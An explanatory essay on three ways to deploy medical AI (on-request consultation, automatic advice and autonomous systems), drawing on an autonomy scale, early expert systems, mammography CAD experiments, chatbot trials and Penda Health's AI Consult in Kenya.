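# Medical AI as adviser or as actor: on-request consultation, automatic advice and autonomous systems

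## Three ways to deploy medical AI: on request, automatic and autonomous

Medical AI is software that takes in information about a patient, such as notes, images or test results, and produces a diagnosis, a recommendation or an order. Clinics can deploy it in three ways. In on-request consultation, the AI gives an opinion only when a clinician asks for one. In automatic advice, the AI checks every case in the workflow and shows advice or alerts without being asked, but the clinician still decides. In an autonomous system, the AI's output takes effect without a clinician approving that particular case. The same model can be used in all three designs, since they differ in how the model is deployed.

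Suppose a 67-year-old woman comes to a clinic after two days of burning when she urinates. She takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and the nurse has recorded a temperature of 38.5 °C. The doctor, who is running late, assumes she has a simple bladder infection and plans to prescribe trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect and can cause bleeding. The clinic has a large language model (LLM), an AI trained on text that can read clinical notes and answer in ordinary language. Given her full record, the model correctly outputs that the fever suggests the infection has reached her kidneys, that she needs a urine culture, and that the antibiotic is a poor choice for someone on warfarin.

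With on-request consultation, the doctor gets that answer only if she opens the tool and asks. She probably won't, because she feels no doubt about a bladder infection. If she does ask, the model has only what she types, so the answer won't include the bleeding risk unless she mentions the warfarin.

With automatic advice, the clinic's software sends the patient's record to the model as soon as a clinician enters a prescription. A warning then appears on her screen, even if she didn't suspect a problem. She can change the prescription or dismiss the warning. If it is her twentieth warning of the morning, she may dismiss it without reading all of it.

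With an autonomous system, the woman may not see a doctor. She answers questions on a screen, and the system orders the culture and sends a prescription for a different antibiotic to the pharmacy. If her record lacks the warfarin because another hospital prescribed it, the pharmacist is the first person who could notice.

All three arrangements exist in practice. German general practice trainees interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* described making their own list of possible diagnoses, then asking an LLM what they had overlooked. In Kenyan clinics, AI Consult checks every visit automatically. Utah has pilot programs in which AI prescribes.

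### Who starts the AI, and whose decision takes effect

A medical AI design is defined by whether a clinician starts the AI or software runs it automatically on every case, and by whose decision puts the output into effect.

| Design | Who starts the AI | Whose decision puts the output into effect |
|---|---|---|
| On-request consultation | Clinician | Clinician |
| Automatic advice | Software | Clinician |
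| Autonomous system | Either | System |

The last row is marked "either" because a human can start an autonomous system. For example, a nurse might photograph a patient's retina and press a button, and the software then issues a result that no doctor reviews. The system is still autonomous because nobody approves the result for that patient.

In the right-hand column, "system" means only that no person makes the decision about this woman and this prescription. People still make decisions about an autonomous system, but they make them earlier and for many cases at once, when they fix its scope of use: the patients, inputs, tasks and actions for which it may operate.

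Who starts the AI matters for a different reason. It determines which cases the AI receives. A doctor who must ask for advice will ask about the cases that worry her, so the AI may never receive a dangerous case that doesn't worry her.

Clinicians seem to distinguish advice from delegation on their own. In the interviews for *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, physicians and nurses distinguished consulting a tool from handing over part of the workflow to a system that starts and coordinates tasks itself, although the interviewers had not introduced that distinction. One nurse welcomed the idea of no longer having to do the organizational work but still wanted to know what the system had done.

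### The A0 to A4 scale

A yes-or-no answer about whose decision takes effect hides some important differences, especially now that software can prepare an order ready to send. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose a scale with five levels. Applied to the woman with the infection, the levels look roughly like this:

| Level | Name | In the woman's case |
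|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The software displays her drug list and a reference page on warfarin interactions |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | The software recommends a culture and another antibiotic; the doctor writes the orders |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | The software fills in both orders; neither goes out until the doctor approves it |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | The software sends the culture order itself, within limits that the clinic has set |
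| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | The software manages her treatment over weeks, changing drugs and doses as results arrive |

Liu and Liu emphasize two boundaries most. One is the "action-enablement boundary" between A1 and A2, where the software begins to prepare something executable, such as an order. A doctor who writes an order herself must choose the drug and the dose, and in doing so she may notice a problem. When the software has prepared the order, her approval is the only remaining check. Liu and Liu therefore require that approval to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. A doctor who releases forty prepared orders with one keystroke would hardly meet that standard, even though she has nominally confirmed each of them.

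The delegation boundary lies between A2 and A3. From A3 on, the software acts without anyone authorizing the particular case at the time. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review from October 2026, draws the same line by treating drafting an order set for approval and placing the order as different levels of agency. It adds that human oversight helps most just before an action with serious or irreversible consequences, and much less as a nominal final check.

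If nobody approves each case, something else has to justify the system's actions, and Liu and Liu propose two documents for this. An "automation scope of practice" would record what the system may do and under which conditions, much as a hospital records which procedures a nurse may perform. An "autonomy safety case" would support that authority with evidence from the actual deployment and list the remaining risks. When the supporting conditions fail, the clinic should be able to withhold an action, suspend it or move it to a lower level of autonomy. For example, if the feed of laboratory results broke, a system that normally sends culture orders by itself could go back to preparing them for sign-off.

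Each level applies to a task and an action within a particular workflow, rather than to a whole product. The same software could be at A1 when it suggests a diagnosis and at A3 when it orders a culture. This is sensible because whether a product is autonomous often depends on the task.

Autonomous systems occupy A3 and A4. On-request consultation and automatic advice both fall between A0 and A2. The scale doesn't distinguish them because Liu and Liu assign levels by who has the authority to execute and whether a human authorizes each case, not by who starts the AI. Yet the woman with the infection would end up with different antibiotics depending on whether an A1 system waited for a question or checked every prescription.

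The scale is a proposal. Its authors apply it to documented systems and invented scenarios but don't claim to have shown that any delegated action is safe. They also say that someone independent still needs to test whether different people would assign the same system to the same level. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, published in June 2026, also classifies systems mainly by how much authority to execute the clinician has delegated, so software that can plan a long chain of steps still ranks low if a dentist must approve the plan first. In both proposals, a higher level does not mean a better design. Liu and Liu call greater autonomy optional and expect A1 or A2 to remain right for some tasks.

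### From the "Greek Oracle" to the automatic alert

On-request consultation came first, and its early history is mostly one of good programs that doctors didn't use. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, advised on antibiotics for serious infections. It worked backward from possible conclusions to the facts needed to support them, so the program determined which questions the doctor answered. Its builders chose this method partly to avoid having the computer interpret free text. As a result, a doctor who knew the crucial fact couldn't enter it until the program prompted for it.

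MYCIN never entered routine patient care. Its builders explain in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* that the main reasons were inconvenience and lack of demand, not the quality of its advice. A doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a series of questions, many of them about laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. A consultation could take half an hour or an hour. Most doctors were also content with the way they chose antibiotics. The builders had data showing a need for better prescribing, but they doubted that individual doctors recognized it.

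INTERNIST-1, from the University of Pittsburgh, covered all of internal medicine. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes a knowledge base of more than 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings. Each link between a finding and a disease had two numbers: how strongly the finding suggests the disease (0 to 5) and how often patients with the disease have the finding (1 to 5). The program turned these into points. In the profile for alcoholic hepatitis, a history of chronic alcoholism has a 2 for suggestiveness and a 4 for frequency. Alcoholic hepatitis gained 10 points if the patient had that history and lost 15 if the patient was known not to have it. A disease also lost 2 to 40 points for each of the patient's findings that it didn't explain, depending on how important that finding was to explain.

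The program then ranked the diseases and determined which ones competed, since a patient can have two diseases at once. It treated two diseases as competitors if together they explained no more of the findings than one of them did alone. It then prompted the user for more facts until it could settle on an answer. Miller and colleagues judged the program not yet reliable enough for clinical use. It was also slow, taking 60 to 90 minutes of the user's time per case, according to Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*. Some of that time was spent translating the patient's findings into the program's vocabulary.

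By 1990 two of the people behind this project had turned against its basic idea. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and Masarie (1990) argued that the early developers' ambitious model of decision support had contributed to the poor acceptance of their programs. In the "Greek Oracle" model, a doctor brings a case to the computer, answers its questions and then defers to it. Shortliffe agreed with their criticism in *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine*, although MYCIN had been his own project. On this account, the model wasted the doctor's skill as an observer and gave the doctor too little control over how to use the program's knowledge. Miller later made the blunter, practical objection that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic abilities when they meet a difficult case.

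The replacement, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), kept the knowledge base but dropped the questioning. It was a set of tools that returned results in seconds or a few minutes. A doctor could enter a fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell count, and get back a ranked list headed by subacute bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart's inner lining. Doctors usually have a diagnosis in mind already, and a second tool let them enter it and get a list of the findings it explained, the expected findings that were absent and the ones nobody had checked yet.

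QMR still ran only when a doctor consulted it. Automatic advice became practical when patient data was stored where programs could access it directly. *Clinical Decision Support Systems (CDSS) for preventive management of COPD patients* contrasts standalone programs, which require the user to type in every finding, with programs built into the health record, which already have the data and can issue alerts without a request. In *Medical diagnostic decision-support systems*, Miller (1994) had already called it common wisdom that diagnostic programs do best where other hospital systems capture the data automatically.

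Federal money helped spread automatic advice in the United States. The HITECH Act of 2009 paid hospitals and doctors more than $30 billion to adopt electronic records, according to *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, and decision support was a condition of payment. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events* lists electronic ordering that checks for allergies and drug interactions among the basic requirements. Adoption of electronic records among eligible hospitals and practices rose from under 10% in 2008 to over 80% in 2015, according to *Live Usability Testing of Two Complex Clinical Decision Support Tools*. Clinicians who used these records also received automatic alerts. *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, cites a study in which primary care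 clinicians in the Veterans Affairs system received more than 100 alerts a day.

### Misses, false alarms and how clinicians respond to them

An AI that looks for a disease can miss it in someone who has it or raise a false alarm in someone who doesn't. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the AI flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the AI clears. Prevalence is the share of the people checked who have the disease.

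When an AI checks every patient, the share of its alerts that are correct depends partly on how common the disease is. In a hypothetical clinic, an AI with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity checks 1,000 patients, of whom 50 (5%) have the disease. It flags 45 of the 50 and misses 5. Of the 950 healthy patients, it clears 855 and raises false alarms for 95. Only 45 of the 140 alerts, about a third, are correct, even though the AI is right about 90% of both the sick and the healthy patients. If prevalence falls to 1%, the same AI flags 9 of 10 sick patients and raises 99 false alarms, so about one alert in twelve is correct.

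Developers can change the threshold at which the AI raises an alert, but reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. A lower threshold catches more disease but produces more false alarms. *Deterministic and stochastic interventions in reducing drug–drug interactions in inappropriate prescribing* describes the same trade-off in drug-interaction warnings, where higher sensitivity often lowers specificity and leads clinicians to stop responding.

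Alert fatigue is the decline in attention to warnings when too many of them are unhelpful. People mention it far more often than they measure it. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* and found only one that stated how to tell whether alert fatigue was present. Most reported how many alerts appeared or how often clinicians overrode them, but a high override rate could just as well mean that clinicians were right to override the alerts. Ray and colleagues recommend looking for a significant and lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline.

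Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or its silence, even when one's own judgment or the evidence contradicts it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, in a discussion of hiring software, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice, as when a doctor prescribes an unsuitable antibiotic that the software recommended. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the software did not flag it, as when a doctor doesn't check the drug list because no warfarin warning appeared. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that automation bias is strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal.

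## Advice on request: what happens when the clinician must decide to ask

An on-request consultation has five steps: noticing doubt, deciding to ask, choosing what to tell the AI, reading the answer and acting on it. A clinician can fail at any of them, even if the AI would have given the right answer, and so could the doctor in the earlier example, whose patient has a urinary infection, a fever and a warfarin prescription.

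| Step | How it can fail | In the woman's case |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing doubt | The doctor is wrong but feels sure | She takes it for a simple bladder infection |
| Deciding to ask | The doctor has a doubt but lets it go | The fever bothers her a little, but she is running late |
| Choosing what to tell the AI | The question omits a fact or assumes the answer | She asks for a dose and doesn't mention the warfarin |
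| Reading the answer | The doctor overlooks good advice or believes bad advice | She finds the dose and skips the line about drug interactions |
| Acting | The doctor agrees with the advice but doesn't carry it out | She means to order a culture and forgets |

These losses multiply. If a doctor asks about half the cases she would get wrong, and half of those consultations lead her to the right decision, the AI corrects only a quarter of her mistakes. A better AI can't help in the cases where she feels no doubt and so doesn't ask. How common those cases are depends on whether doctors are less confident when they are wrong.

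### Do doctors feel less sure when they are wrong?

*Bold and Wrong*, from the malpractice insurer CRICO, describes a 2013 study in which Meyer and colleagues gave 118 American internists four written cases, two easier and two harder. The internists diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 on a scale from 0 to 10.

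On the harder cases, the internists were no more likely to say they wanted a second opinion, a colleague's view or a referral, according to Credentialing Resource Center's *Physicians' diagnostic overconfidence may be harming patients*. They did ask for more reference materials, which may matter for chatbots because opening one is closer to looking something up than to phoning a specialist. However, the harder cases were extremely hard. The doctors were right 6% of the time, so almost any level of confidence would look excessive.

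*Do physicians know when their diagnoses are correct?* (Friedman, Gatti and colleagues, 2005) came closer to measuring the decision to ask. The study gave difficult cases to 72 medical students, 72 residents and 72 faculty internists, and measured confidence by how likely each person was to seek help with the diagnosis. Faculty confidence matched correctness in 64% of cases, according to *You think the diagnosis is correct* in Today's Hospitalist. Faculty were overconfident in 36% of the remaining cases. That works out to about 13% of all cases in which an experienced internist had the wrong diagnosis and was not inclined to get help. In another 23%, the internist was right but inclined to get help anyway.

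The same calculation gives about 15% for residents and under 6% for students, presumably because students expect to need help. So a doctor's wish for help is only a weak indicator of whether she is wrong. Friedman and colleagues concluded that decision support can't rely only on clinicians' own sense of when they need it.

Newer studies mostly agree. In *Comparison of physician and artificial intelligence-based symptom checker diagnostic accuracy*, from 2022, rheumatologists gave themselves a 61% chance of being right on the cases they solved and 55% on the cases they didn't. *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology*, from 2023, found high confidence in both correct and incorrect diagnoses.

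*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a 2025 study of ear infections, is a partial counterexample. Participants were less confident about the types of diagnosis they got wrong more often, and the most experienced group was both the most accurate and the most confident. But these results compare types of diagnosis and groups of people. A doctor could know that she is weaker on one condition and still be unable to tell which of her diagnoses are wrong, which she would need to know to ask for advice at the right time.

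### Mammograms with hidden marks

Mammography offers direct comparisons of on-request and automatic advice because software can show the same kind of mark either way. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks areas of an X-ray that might contain a tumor, and traditionally shows all its marks as prompts. Dutch researchers instead built a workstation that hid the marks until a reader clicked on a suspicious spot. If the software had flagged that spot, the workstation showed an outline and a malignancy score for it alone.

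*Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* reports a 2010 test of this workstation. Four screening radiologists and five non-radiologists read 120 mammograms, 40 of which contained a cancer that the original screeners had missed. At false-alarm rates below 10%, the readers' average sensitivity rose from 25.1% without CAD to 34.8% with it, and reading time barely changed. The non-radiologists' sensitivity rose more, from 25.2% to 39.2%, than the radiologists', which rose from 24.9% to 29.3%. One of the four radiologists did worse with CAD.

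The design is based on the idea that when radiologists miss a tumor, they have usually seen it but misjudged it. If they don't see it at all, they have no reason to click on it. On average, readers neither reported nor clicked on 5 of the 41 correct marks, so on-request CAD couldn't help with those. They also left about half of the 546 false marks unopened, which spared them a lot of distraction. However, the readers knew roughly what proportion of cases contained cancer, which probably made them look harder and click more than they would in ordinary screening.

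*Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography* (Hupse, Samulski and colleagues, 2013) compared prompts with marks that stayed hidden until the reader queried them. Nine screening radiologists and three residents read 200 cases, 80 of them with cancer, once with each version. The study measured accuracy as roughly the average share of cancers that a reader located correctly at false-alarm rates between 0 and 20%. Accuracy was 0.57 without CAD and 0.62 when readers could query the hidden marks, but was unchanged with prompts.

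Readers clicked on only a few regions and therefore saw fewer false marks, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts*. They paid more attention to a region when the software's score disagreed with their own impression, which the researchers thought might have led to better decisions. In *Computer-aided detection as a decision assistant*, Samulski, Snoeren and colleagues (2011) got a similar result with chest X-rays. Hidden marks worked better than prompts at low false-alarm rates, though none of the six readers was a radiologist.

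Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, got a much less favorable result for on-request marks. She recruited 20 people with no training in reading mammograms, most of them about 19 years old, and excluded one from the analysis. Each participant viewed 1,000 images in each of two conditions, with a cancer in 10% of the images. In the automatic condition, any CAD mark appeared with the image. In the on-request condition, participants first answered whether they saw a cancer and then chose whether to check with CAD.

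Participants checked the on-request marks in only 34% of trials. They checked slightly more often when a cancer was present (39.9%) than when there was none (34.5%), but chance could explain the difference. They missed 32% of the cancers with on-request marks and 26% with automatic marks, but raised false alarms on only 17% of the cancer-free images with on-request marks, compared with 30% with automatic marks. In the trials where participants did check, they missed about the same share of cancers as with automatic marks, which suggests that the extra misses came from not asking.

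Kunar's second experiment removed the decision to ask. Another 20 participants looked at each image and answered, then always saw any marks the software had made and answered again. They missed 21% of cancers, against 29% when the marks appeared from the start, with no significant difference in false alarms. The improvement came mainly from images where the software had marked the wrong spot. When the mark was on the cancer, participants did slightly worse with the delay, missing 11% of those cancers against 6% when they saw the mark immediately. Kunar suspects that some of them held on to their first answer. She recommends the delayed version as the default for clinics, and notes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already required readers to view the image alone first.

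Several differences could explain why on-request marks did well in the Dutch experiments and poorly in Kunar's:

- **Prevalence.** Cancer was present in 40% of Hupse's cases and 10% of Kunar's, while in real screening it is present in under 1%. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and need more evidence before they report one.
- **Expertise.** Hupse's readers had training in breast imaging. A radiologist who clicks on a shadow usually has some reason to suspect it, whereas a beginner may not know where doubt is warranted.
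- **Task.** The Dutch software gave a score for a spot that the reader was already considering. Kunar's participants had to decide whether to check a whole image, and the marks had no score.

Kunar's 34% is a poor estimate of how often radiologists would ask for advice in a clinic. In her second experiment, participants took about 1.3 seconds on average to give their first answer, while the radiologists in the 2010 study spent about 70 seconds on a case. A student with a thousand images to get through and no patient at risk has good reason to skip an optional check. The experiment does show that an optional tool can lose its benefit, because people may not use it or may not pick the cases where they need it. Kunar points out that Hupse's trained readers also made limited use of the marks, though nobody published the exact share.

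### How the question shapes the answer

A mammography reader only has to click on the image to request advice, but a doctor consulting a chatbot usually has to describe the patient. If she has already settled on a diagnosis, she may leave out findings that don't fit it, since they seem irrelevant to her.

A hypothetical calculation shows how much one omission can matter. Suppose that 10% of women with these urinary symptoms have a kidney infection and the rest have a bladder infection, and that fever is six times as common with a kidney infection. Without considering the fever, the odds of a kidney infection are 1 to 9. The fever multiplies them by six, to 6 to 9, which is a probability of 40%. An AI that reasoned perfectly would give a probability of 10% if the doctor didn't mention the fever and 40% if she did. The 10% would be correct for the patient she described, so it would seem to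 support her mistaken confidence.

A leading question causes a different problem. If the doctor asks what dose of trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole to give for a bladder infection, she has already assumed the diagnosis and chosen the drug. The AI can give her the correct dose without helping her. She would do better to paste in the whole note and ask what else could explain the symptoms and what to check before prescribing.

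Changes to a case description that shouldn't matter can still affect a model's answer. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a test from 100 consultations in which primary care doctors had written to specialists. For each case, physicians chose ten changes, such as an extra item of medical history, that altered the description but not the appropriate advice. Every model did worse on the altered cases, but performance dropped less for clinical tools that search medical references before answering than for general-purpose LLMs.

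An AI can make up for a poor question by asking for the missing information, as MYCIN did at length, but doctors who use chatbots seem to prefer short conversations. In a trial by Wu and colleagues, doctors averaged 1.8 exchanges with the AI when they used it, which leaves little room for follow-up questions.

### Reading the answer and acting on it

Doctors who receive a correct answer often don't use it. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, on difficult written cases. Those in the AI group gave their own diagnoses, then saw suggestions that GPT-5 had prepared in advance. They didn't have to notice a doubt, decide to ask or write a question, so the trial isolates the last two steps.

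The AI group included the right diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of cases, against 37.2% in the group without AI. GPT-5 alone did so in 77.1%. Participants corrected only 85 of the 178 responses in which they had started out wrong and GPT-5 was right. Wrong suggestions rarely did harm, leading participants to abandon 1 of 69 initially correct answers.

Physicians are also more likely to accept an AI's answer when its citations seem to support it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw an LLM's answer with its citations and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician was wrong and the AI was right, the physician adopted the AI's answer 76.9% of the time if at least one citation seemed to support it, and 34.0% of the time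 if none did.

When the AI was wrong, citations reduced safety. Physicians who had been right kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. The numbers are small, and the physicians themselves judged whether a citation was supportive, so those who already found the AI's answer convincing may have judged more generously. Still, the result casts doubt on the hope that citations alone will let doctors catch the AI's mistakes. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a 2026 radiology experiment, likewise found that the format of the advice strongly affected how much it helped. Neither a standard answer nor a list of possible diagnoses clearly improved on having no AI.

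The confidence that stops a doctor from asking AI for advice can also lead her to dismiss the advice when she does ask. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, many clinicians interviewed about detecting melanoma described AI as a way to validate a decision they had already made. The paper also cites experimental evidence that experienced clinicians largely ignored AI output when they felt confident. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners looking for signs of cancer in the esophagus also disregarded correct AI suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases.

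### Trials of optional chatbots

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known trial of an optional chatbot, though it is now mostly of historical interest. In late 2023, 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. All of them could use their usual resources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the diagnoses, the arguments for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

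GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers had given it the full case with a prompt they had refined over several rounds, while the physicians got no training in prompting. Goh and colleagues thought this might explain the gap. Physicians may also have stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, points out that the trial tested none of these explanations. Simple refusal to try the tool can't explain the gap, because every physician in the GPT-4 group whose transcript survived had used it at least once.

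Later trials have been more favorable. In another trial by Goh's group, 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in five written cases. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points but added about two minutes per case. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that physicians with GPT-4 still didn't clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

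Some of the largest gains came among people who started from a low level. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial with 68 students, those with ChatGPT-4o put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, against 32.4% for those without it. Qazi and colleagues (2026) trained physicians in a lower-middle-income country to use AI before testing them. Bentegeac and colleagues report that these physicians scored 71.4% with an LLM and 42.6% without. The training may have helped, but the trials also differ in their models, cases and scoring, so it's hard to say how much. Everett and colleagues (2026) again found that doctors did better with AI than without it but no better than the AI alone. They also varied whether the doctor or the AI gave an opinion first.

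Nearly all of these trials make it unusually easy to ask for advice. Participants know they are being tested on difficult cases, the cases are already written up, and the chatbot is open in front of them. In practice, a doctor on a busy morning first has to pick out the difficult patient from twenty ordinary ones.

The trial by Wu and colleagues shows most clearly what happens when physicians are free to choose whether to use AI. They gave 101 US generalist physicians six consultations each: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. Physicians wrote better plans when they had access to AI, but the gains were modest, and many made little or no use of it. Those who used AI scored much higher than those who didn't, but this gap overstates AI's contribution if keener or more careful physicians were more likely to use it.

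The physicians who did ask left out many of the appropriate recommendations GPT-5.4 gave them. If they had added everything it recommended, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and GPT-5.4's own advice. Most of the serious errors in the AI systems' advice were also omissions, so a doctor who uses only part of an answer can miss both what the AI omitted and what the doctor left out.

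### How many clinicians use chatbots

LLM use is now common among doctors. Wu and colleagues cite a figure of 66% for use among American physicians, and an industry estimate that more than 100 million Americans received care in 2025 from a physician who had used a clinical AI tool. Part of the growth in use comes from software that writes up visits or is built into the health record, so the 66% doesn't mean two-thirds of physicians ask AI for diagnoses. Among the 97 mostly French participants in the trial by Bentegeac and colleagues, 38 never used LLMs and 14 used them daily.

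Companies also offer clinical AI tools directly to physicians, so a doctor can start using one that her hospital hasn't bought. This makes it hard to know how much of this use hospitals have approved, or what patient information doctors type in. The hospital may also have no record of a consultation that went wrong.

None of these figures measures uptake, the share of cases in which a clinician uses an AI that is available. A doctor who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as a user, even if she sees a hundred patients that week and is wrong about several of them. AI Consult, which now checks every visit in its Kenyan clinics, also began as a tool that clinicians had to choose to use.

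## Automatic advice: a system that checks every visit

Penda Health is a social enterprise with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. In 2024, its clinicians had to press a button to get advice from its AI Consult tool. In January 2025, Penda began giving them a version that checks every visit automatically. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor.

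Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how the automatic version helped Vyonne Njeri, one of these clinical officers. She thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold, but a yellow alert advised her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened, heard a sign of a possible heart defect and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the defect. Njeri says she would otherwise have sent him home. An on-request tool could have helped only if she had thought to consult it.

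### Version 1: advice at the press of a button

Version 1 appeared in February 2024 and gave feedback only when a clinician pressed the button. She chose the kind of feedback she wanted, such as a one-paragraph summary or a full review of the case, and the software then sent the visit's record, without the patient's identity, to an OpenAI model. She didn't have to describe the patient again, so she couldn't leave out a finding that was already in the record.

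*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians used AI Consult in about 60% of visits. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower figure from system logs, 21.7% of 258,106 visits between February and the start of October 2024. Uptake rose from 4% to 47% during that period, so the 60% probably describes a later peak.

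Some clinicians told the interviewers that they used the tool only for complex or ambiguous cases. Obong’o and colleagues concluded that clinicians' overconfidence makes a tool of this kind less useful, since they don't ask for help they don't think they need. Version 2 was partly a response to this finding. Other obstacles included unreliable internet connections and suggestions of drugs that aren't available in Kenya.

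In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians assessed 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024 in which a clinician had requested the AI's full review. In 62% of them, the clinician changed nothing in response to the review, despite having asked for it. The physicians judged that 7.8% of the AI's responses contained harmful recommendations, most often an inappropriate drug. In one harmless error, the model interpreted "FGC" as female genital circumcision when the clinician meant "fair general condition."

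Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful recommendations but only 22% of the beneficial ones. This is worrying, but the two rates may not be comparable. When the researchers rechecked the cases with major safety concerns, most involved omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician could "adopt" such advice by leaving her plan unchanged, but she had to change it to adopt beneficial advice.

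Penda's own quality team had audited 100 earlier cases and found no unsafe responses. A rate of 7.8% would predict about eight. The two groups of reviewers probably had different standards for what counts as harmful.

### Version 2: a check each time the clinician leaves a field

Version 2 runs whenever a clinician finishes typing in one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medications) and moves to another part of the record. The software sends the record so far to the model, GPT-4o, with instructions that describe Penda's clinics, summarize relevant guidelines and give examples of suitable responses. The model returns a color, a reason for it and an action to consider.

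| Color | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A check mark |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A ringing bell that she can open or ignore |
| Red | A safety-critical problem | A pop-up that she must view and acknowledge before continuing |

The clinician has to acknowledge a red alert, but she can close the pop-up without changing her plan, so the system is still giving automatic advice.

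Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. It first considered running the check only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the next steps and found it uncomfortable to change them. Checking after each field solves this problem only if clinicians type during the visit. Some were used to writing their notes later, when the patient might already have collected the drugs, so Penda had to coach them to type during the visit.

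Speed mattered for the same reason. When many clinicians began using the tool at once, its advice arrived too late, so Penda reworked the code to bring the average response time below three seconds. The green check mark was also a late addition. Without it, clinicians waited in case an alert was coming.

Nobody randomized clinicians between the two versions, so the switch doesn't show how much automatic checking helped by itself. Version 2 also gave shorter answers, sorted them by severity and had local guidelines in its instructions, which version 1 lacked. Penda then added a coaching campaign. Both main studies of version 2 compared it with care in which clinicians saw no AI advice, rather than with version 1.

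### Setting the threshold for a red alert

Many older alert systems look for one thing, such as sepsis, a stroke or a drug interaction. AI Consult looks for anything wrong with a visit, so it has no single numerical threshold that Penda can raise or lower. Written definitions and examples in the model's instructions set the threshold for a red alert.

Penda included examples that made missing vital signs a red alert, because clinicians need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. In early testing, missing details of the patient's history also produced red alerts. These alerts weren't unreasonable, but acting on all of them would have meant changing too much about how clinicians took notes, so Penda made the threshold more lenient. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reports that the software had also raised alerts about missing blood pressure readings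 for children, which Penda doesn't routinely take.

A programming mistake caused another kind of false alarm. If a clinician was typing when a red alert appeared, the system treated acknowledging the alert as leaving the field and ran another check. That check could produce another red alert about her unfinished notes, and the cycle could repeat. Penda's engineers found the loop in testing and removed it.

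Frequent checks make it harder to keep false alarms down. In the 2025 study, clinicians with AI Consult received 155,450 responses over 20,589 visits, or about 7.5 per visit. If each check independently had a 5% chance of producing a needless red alert, about a third of visits would have at least one.

The colors do carry information. Korom and colleagues compared the last color in each category with the ratings of physicians who hadn't seen the AI's output:

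| Last color | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

The error rate for the choice of tests was about the same whatever the color of the light. A third of the visits with a green light for treatment still had a treatment error. A clinician who takes a green light as confirmation may stop looking for mistakes the AI missed.

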